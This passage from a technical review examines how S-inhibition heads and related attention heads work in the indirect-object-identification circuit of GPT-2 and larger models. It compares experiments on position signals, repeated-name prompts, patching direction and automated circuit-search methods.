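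Merullo and colleagues then set the components to the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This suggests that the name mover can often retrieve the right object when it receives the right position signal, so some of the model's errors come from an incorrect signal. The researchers had to know where the right answer was to make this change, so it doesn't make the model better at the task on its own.

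Merullo and colleagues report that, on ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. The heads often attend from a comma to earlier items. The published examples support this best for head 8.6, with phrases such as "respectable and noble", and are more mixed for the other three heads. The examples were selected for high attention, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs.

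### What does "position" mean?

Position matters most in all the experiments, but researchers describe it in different ways. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mainly the distance between S1 and S2. Makelov and colleagues treat it as a binary signal for the first or second name. Merullo and colleagues describe it as an index into a list, which is equivalent to the binary signal when there are two names but extends to longer lists.

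Wang and colleagues tested whether the signal depends on absolute position in the text by taking the heads' output from sentences with a longer prefix. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which rules out a signal based on absolute position. But the prefix moved both mentions of John by the same amount and kept the names in order, so the test cannot separate the effect of the names' order from that of the distance between the two mentions. The six datasets cannot separate them either. In the example sentence, swapping Mary and the first John changes the order and also increases the distance from six tokens to eight.

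The trained direction gives some support to the binary reading, because it clearly separated the two name orders on templates not used in training. If those templates differ in length, a distance signal should separate the orders less cleanly. Distance is also doubtful because the name mover's key at S1 can't contain the distance to S2, which comes later in the sentence. A distance would first have to be converted into something the keys do contain, such as whether a name came first. A direct test would add words between the first clause and the second "John" while keeping the names in the same order.

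The laundry list results favour an index over a purely binary signal, because different settings select different places in a list. But later items also lie further along in the text, so the task does not fully distinguish an index from other measures of location. The researchers also chose the settings themselves, so although head 9.9 can respond to an index, the S-inhibition heads may not normally produce a complete one.

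Work with sparse autoencoders suggests another possibility. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations as weighted sums of features, ideally with only a few active at once so that people can interpret each one (*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, 2024, which also studies IOI). In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used such features to trace the answer "Mary" in two prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names.

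The two prompts used largely different features. When the sentence began "When John and Mary", the token after the first "John" was "and". Induction heads carried that information to the second "John", and features at END then retrieved the name that followed "and". When it began "When Mary and John", Mary came before "and", and different features retrieved a name marked as central to the text. On this account, the position signal describes a name's place relative to "and". This may also explain how an induction head's output can indicate a location, a question Wang and colleagues left open.

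In this account, the S-inhibition heads' signal makes the name movers attend more to the right name, whereas in the usual account it makes them attend less to the wrong one. With only two names the difference hardly matters, because raising one name's attention score has the same effect on the ratio of their attention weights as lowering the other's.

The evidence comes from only two prompts, and Ge and colleagues warn that it may not generalise. Their analysis also discarded about a fifth of the variation in the attention output of layers 7 and 8, which their autoencoders did not explain. They list 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10 as the S-inhibition heads, omitting 7.9 and 8.6 from the original four and adding 7.6. A signal based only on "and" is also hard to reconcile with the laundry lists, where commas separate most items but the name mover can still be steered to many of them.

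## Do the findings hold for other prompts, models and search methods?

The procedure that Wang and colleagues propose drops any name that occurs twice, so it can't choose between the names when both are repeated, as in "When John and Mary went to the park, Mary was happy. John gave a book to", where the correct name is Mary. On prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23 and that GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The second "Mary" clearly interferes, but the model still usually ranks the correct name higher, which dropping repeated names can't explain.

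### Prompts that repeat both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both the published circuit and the full model on such prompts. DoubleIO prompts repeat both names, as in the example above. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time by adding "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives the logit differences for 200 prompts of each kind.

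| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

Nainani and colleagues say the full model's average logit difference of 2.118 means that it chooses Mary about 89% of the time. That percentage matches the probability of Mary relative to the other name that a logit difference of 2.118 implies. It does not appear to be the share of prompts the model answered correctly, so it is not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' error rate.

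The surprising figures are those for the published circuit, which beats the full model on prompts that its supposed procedure cannot solve. Nainani and colleagues trace this to the way researchers test a circuit, and call the effect "S2 hacking". It arises as follows:

1. To run the circuit alone, researchers mean-ablate every path outside it.
2. Wang and colleagues found the circuit on ordinary prompts, where John is the only repeated name. The paths it keeps into the duplicate-token and induction heads therefore start from S2, the second "John".
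3. On a DoubleIO prompt, the ablation removes the corresponding paths from the second "Mary" (IO2).
4. The S-inhibition heads now receive information about only one repeated name, John, and steer the name movers away from it.

The test therefore biases the circuit towards the right answer. Among the S-inhibition heads, 8.6 shows this most clearly. In the full model it attends about equally to S2 and IO2, but in the isolated circuit it gives S2 more than twice as much attention as IO2. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 already attend mainly to S2 in the full model, and 8.10 also favours it. These three heads could explain why the model still tends to predict Mary.

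Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts to see what the full model does. The same four heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. The name movers, induction heads, duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads also kept their roles, so all 26 heads of the original circuit reappeared.

The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 connections to the original circuit's 110. These carry information from IO2 into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. The TripleIO circuit adds 20 connections to the original. The new connections hurt performance because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress Mary as well. On DoubleIO prompts, adding them lowers the circuit's logit difference to about 77% of the full model's, compared with 129% for the original circuit, so the new circuit describes the model better.

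Part of this overlap comes from the method, since Nainani and colleagues started from the published circuit when they tested which connections to restore. The path patching is stronger evidence because it covered every head in the model and still found the same four. Nainani and colleagues call these heads simply "inhibition heads" on the new prompts, since the heads can act against either name.

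A smaller, informal test in 2026 added a second "Mary" inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". It compared 128 such prompts with matched prompts that used a neutral place name. At the second "Mary", the duplicate-token heads gave the first one 53% to 57% of their attention on average. The S-inhibition heads still put most of their attention on S2. The logit difference fell by only 0.23, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The test recorded attention without patching any head, so it can't show that the S-inhibition heads' preference for S2 protected the answer.

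The three sets of results make it unlikely that repetition alone determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. Duplicate-token heads can mark both names as repeated, yet most S-inhibition heads still favour John. Something else must select that name, and Wang and colleagues said they did not understand this step.

The heads may favour the most recent repeated name, or they may favour the subject of the last clause. The second "John" is both in the DoubleIO and "Mary Park" examples, so prompts that place the second "Mary" after the second "John" would help to separate these explanations. The amount of interference also seems to depend on how the extra name is used. In Nainani and colleagues' test, "Mary was happy" lowered the logit difference by 1.37, about six times the effect of "Mary Park", but the templates differed in other ways too.

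Nainani and colleagues propose previous-token head 2.2 as the place where the model selects between the names. This head attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when Mary comes first. This is puzzling, because if head 2.2 passes on more information about Mary, the later heads should suppress that name more and performance should get worse. Nainani and colleagues leave the details of the selection to future work.

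### GPT-2 medium and a task about colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the search in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 24 layers of 16 heads. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on all 1,000 of their IOI prompts. Working backwards from the output, they again found heads that copy names, then three inhibition heads that affect the copying heads' queries, then duplicate-token and induction heads that feed into the inhibition heads' values. The inhibition heads are 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper lists as 13.14 in its path-patching results but 13.13 elsewhere, presumably because of a misprint.

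The larger model also suppresses John in a second way. Its head 19.1 attends to S2 and directly lowers John's logit, and it has a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small instead attend to Mary and lower her logit. Head 19.1 gets its input from a mostly different set of heads, so it is not just another receiver of the inhibition signal. The two kinds of suppression overlap a little, because inhibition head 12.3 also directly lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

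Merullo and colleagues then tested GPT-2 medium on a task called Colored Objects. After one worked example, the prompt lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always chose one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. It reused most of the IOI heads for this task, including the main copying heads. The inhibition heads were active but did not help the model choose the right colour. They attended to the colour words without favouring the wrong ones, and patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

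The researchers then forced selected heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The 93.7% figure therefore combines the effects of three inhibition heads and one head that lowers logits directly. The 81.5% figure is closer to the effect of inhibition alone, although some of it may come from head 12.3's direct effect on the logits.

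To check the mechanism, Merullo and colleagues also measured the copying heads on the 496 prompts that the model originally answered correctly. The heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The IOI account predicts these changes, so they are good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and copying heads is not specific to names.

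The researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress, as in the later laundry-list experiments, so this result is not evidence that the model uses this link on its own to solve the colour task. The researchers suggest that the model works out which object the question is about too late for the inhibition heads to use the information. The heads that gather this information are mostly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so few layers separate them.

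### Models with about a billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for S-inhibition heads in three models from different training pipelines: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The first two use all their parameters for every token, while OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about one billion of its seven billion. Xu selected the five strongest candidates in each model, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

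| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Change with candidate heads ablated | Average change with random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | -33 points | -4.4 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | -32 points | -6.6 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +1 point | -10.6 points |

Accuracy here is how often the right name was the most probable next token. Ablating the candidate heads did not reduce OLMoE's accuracy, but it lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the heads contributed most of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The candidate heads mattered in all three models, though other classes of head sometimes mattered more. In Pythia 1B, for example, ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points.

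It is less clear that these are S-inhibition heads. Xu selected heads that, from END, put at least 10% of their attention on either mention of the subject and at least twice as much there as on the indirect object. The original definition also requires a head to change the name movers' queries, but Xu did not test this. Xu describes the heads in OLMo as writing a signal that lowers the subject's logit. That description fits head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, or the copy-suppression heads in Pythia, better than the four heads in GPT-2 small.

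Xu's experiment therefore supports the broader claim that these models rely on late heads that read the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues' work on Pythia is better evidence for the narrower claim that the models have S-inhibition heads because, unlike Xu's, it tested whether candidate heads acted through the name movers.

In a comparison with GPT-2 small, Xu reports that this model prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts and concludes that it can't do the task. But Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and several later counts were close to that. The low figure probably reflects a difference in set-up, and it isn't a good reason to think the task needs a larger model.

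### How the comparison prompt changes a head's importance

Even within GPT-2 small, a head's measured importance depends on the direction of patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared two versions, which researchers call noising and denoising. Both use an ordinary prompt, $a$, and a prompt with three unrelated names, $c$. Let $Y(p,q)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ but one head has its output from prompt $q$. Then

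$$\text{noising} = Y(a,a)-Y(a,c)$$

$$\text{denoising} = Y(c,a)-Y(c,c)$$

Noising measures how much the model's performance falls when one head lacks the relevant information, and denoising measures how much it rises when only that head has it. The two would be equal if the head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, and the difference between them is called the interaction. The table shows averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with each head's rank among all 144 heads.

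| Head | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 1.214 (1st) | -0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 |
| 7.9 | 0.991 (3rd) | 0.197 (8th) | 0.794 |
| 8.10 | 0.960 (4th) | 0.254 (7th) | 0.706 |
| 7.3 | 0.505 (6th) | 0.127 (10th) | 0.378 |

Head 8.6 is the most important head in the model by one measure but close to irrelevant by the other, denoising. This is probably because a three-name prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy, so redirecting them cannot raise Mary's score much. The result for 8.6 therefore fits the original account well, but a researcher who used only denoising would miss the head. The small positive values for the other three heads suggest that they also affect the two names' scores in some other way.

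Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched heads in pairs, combining each S-inhibition head with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. In all 36 pairs, patching one head made the other matter less, as expected if the earlier heads supply information that the S-inhibition heads pass on. The strongest link was between induction head 5.5 and head 8.6.

The S-inhibition heads also affect the negative name movers, which lower Mary's logit. Patching head 8.6 reduced the negative effect of head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62 and that of head 11.10 from 0.83 to 0.41. The negative name movers apparently use some of the same directions as the heads that raise Mary's logit, so they cancel part of the S-inhibition heads' benefit later in the model.

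The rankings also depend on the comparison prompt. With three-name prompts, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlated at only 0.509. When the comparison prompt swapped the two names, the correlation rose to 0.919, but noising then ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which it had ranked second with three-name prompts.

The position signal may explain this. If Mary and John trade places throughout the sentence, the repeated name still appears in the same positions, so patching heads that carry only position information would change little. A search with swapped names could therefore find the S-inhibition heads but miss much of the circuit that supplies their input.

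### Automated searches

Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by hand, which is slow. Edge attribution patching is a much faster method that estimates the effect of patching every connection in a model at once. For a connection that carries $e$ on the ordinary prompt and $e'$ on the comparison prompt, the estimated effect on a loss $L$ is

$$(e-e')^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

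A fast way to estimate how much a connection affects the loss is to multiply the change in its signal by the slope of the loss, as if the loss changed along a straight line. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that this method failed to recover all four S-inhibition heads when it had to discard about 94% of connections. Their method uses the fast estimate only for a generous first selection, then trains a mask to choose among the remaining connections. It retained all four heads and took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for training the mask on the whole model and 4 for the fast estimate alone.

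Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to S-inhibition heads working together, which they say makes each head less important individually. The noising results above suggest otherwise, since exact patching ranks the four heads 1st, 3rd, 4th and 6th when it tests them one at a time. The straight-line estimate may be the problem instead. A name mover that already gives Mary most of its attention hardly responds to a slight change in its query, so the slope can be small even when removing the whole signal would have a large effect. Dividing a head's influence among many separate connections could also push each connection below the cut-off.

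*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library called CircuitKIT and uses it to compare six search algorithms on GPT-2 small. The paper scores whole heads and MLPs instead of single connections, and counts how many of 15 known IOI heads appear among each algorithm's top 15 components.

| Algorithm | Known heads found (of 15) |
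|---|---|
| EAP-GP, a variant of edge attribution patching | 10 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 9 |
| EAP-IG, another variant | 9 |
| IBCircuit, which trains a mask | 5 |
| ACDC, which removes connections one by one | 2 |
| CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0 |

The 15 heads come from several classes, so these totals don't show how many S-inhibition heads each method recovered. But Seth and colleagues report that the three attribution methods concentrated on name movers and S-inhibition heads. Edge attribution patching can therefore find at least some S-inhibition heads when it scores whole components, though it lost some in Gu and colleagues' stricter test on connections. ACDC scored low partly because the comparison forced its variable number of connections into a fixed number of components.

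Of the 15 components CD-T ranked highest, 12 were MLPs and none were known heads, yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of how well it reproduced the model's behaviour. The circuit used in those tests was much larger than the top 15 components. At the same setting, the library kept about 70% of the components in two other models. A circuit of that size could easily include all four S-inhibition heads even if CD-T ranked none of them highly, so the scores don't necessarily mean that GPT-2 small can do the task without them.
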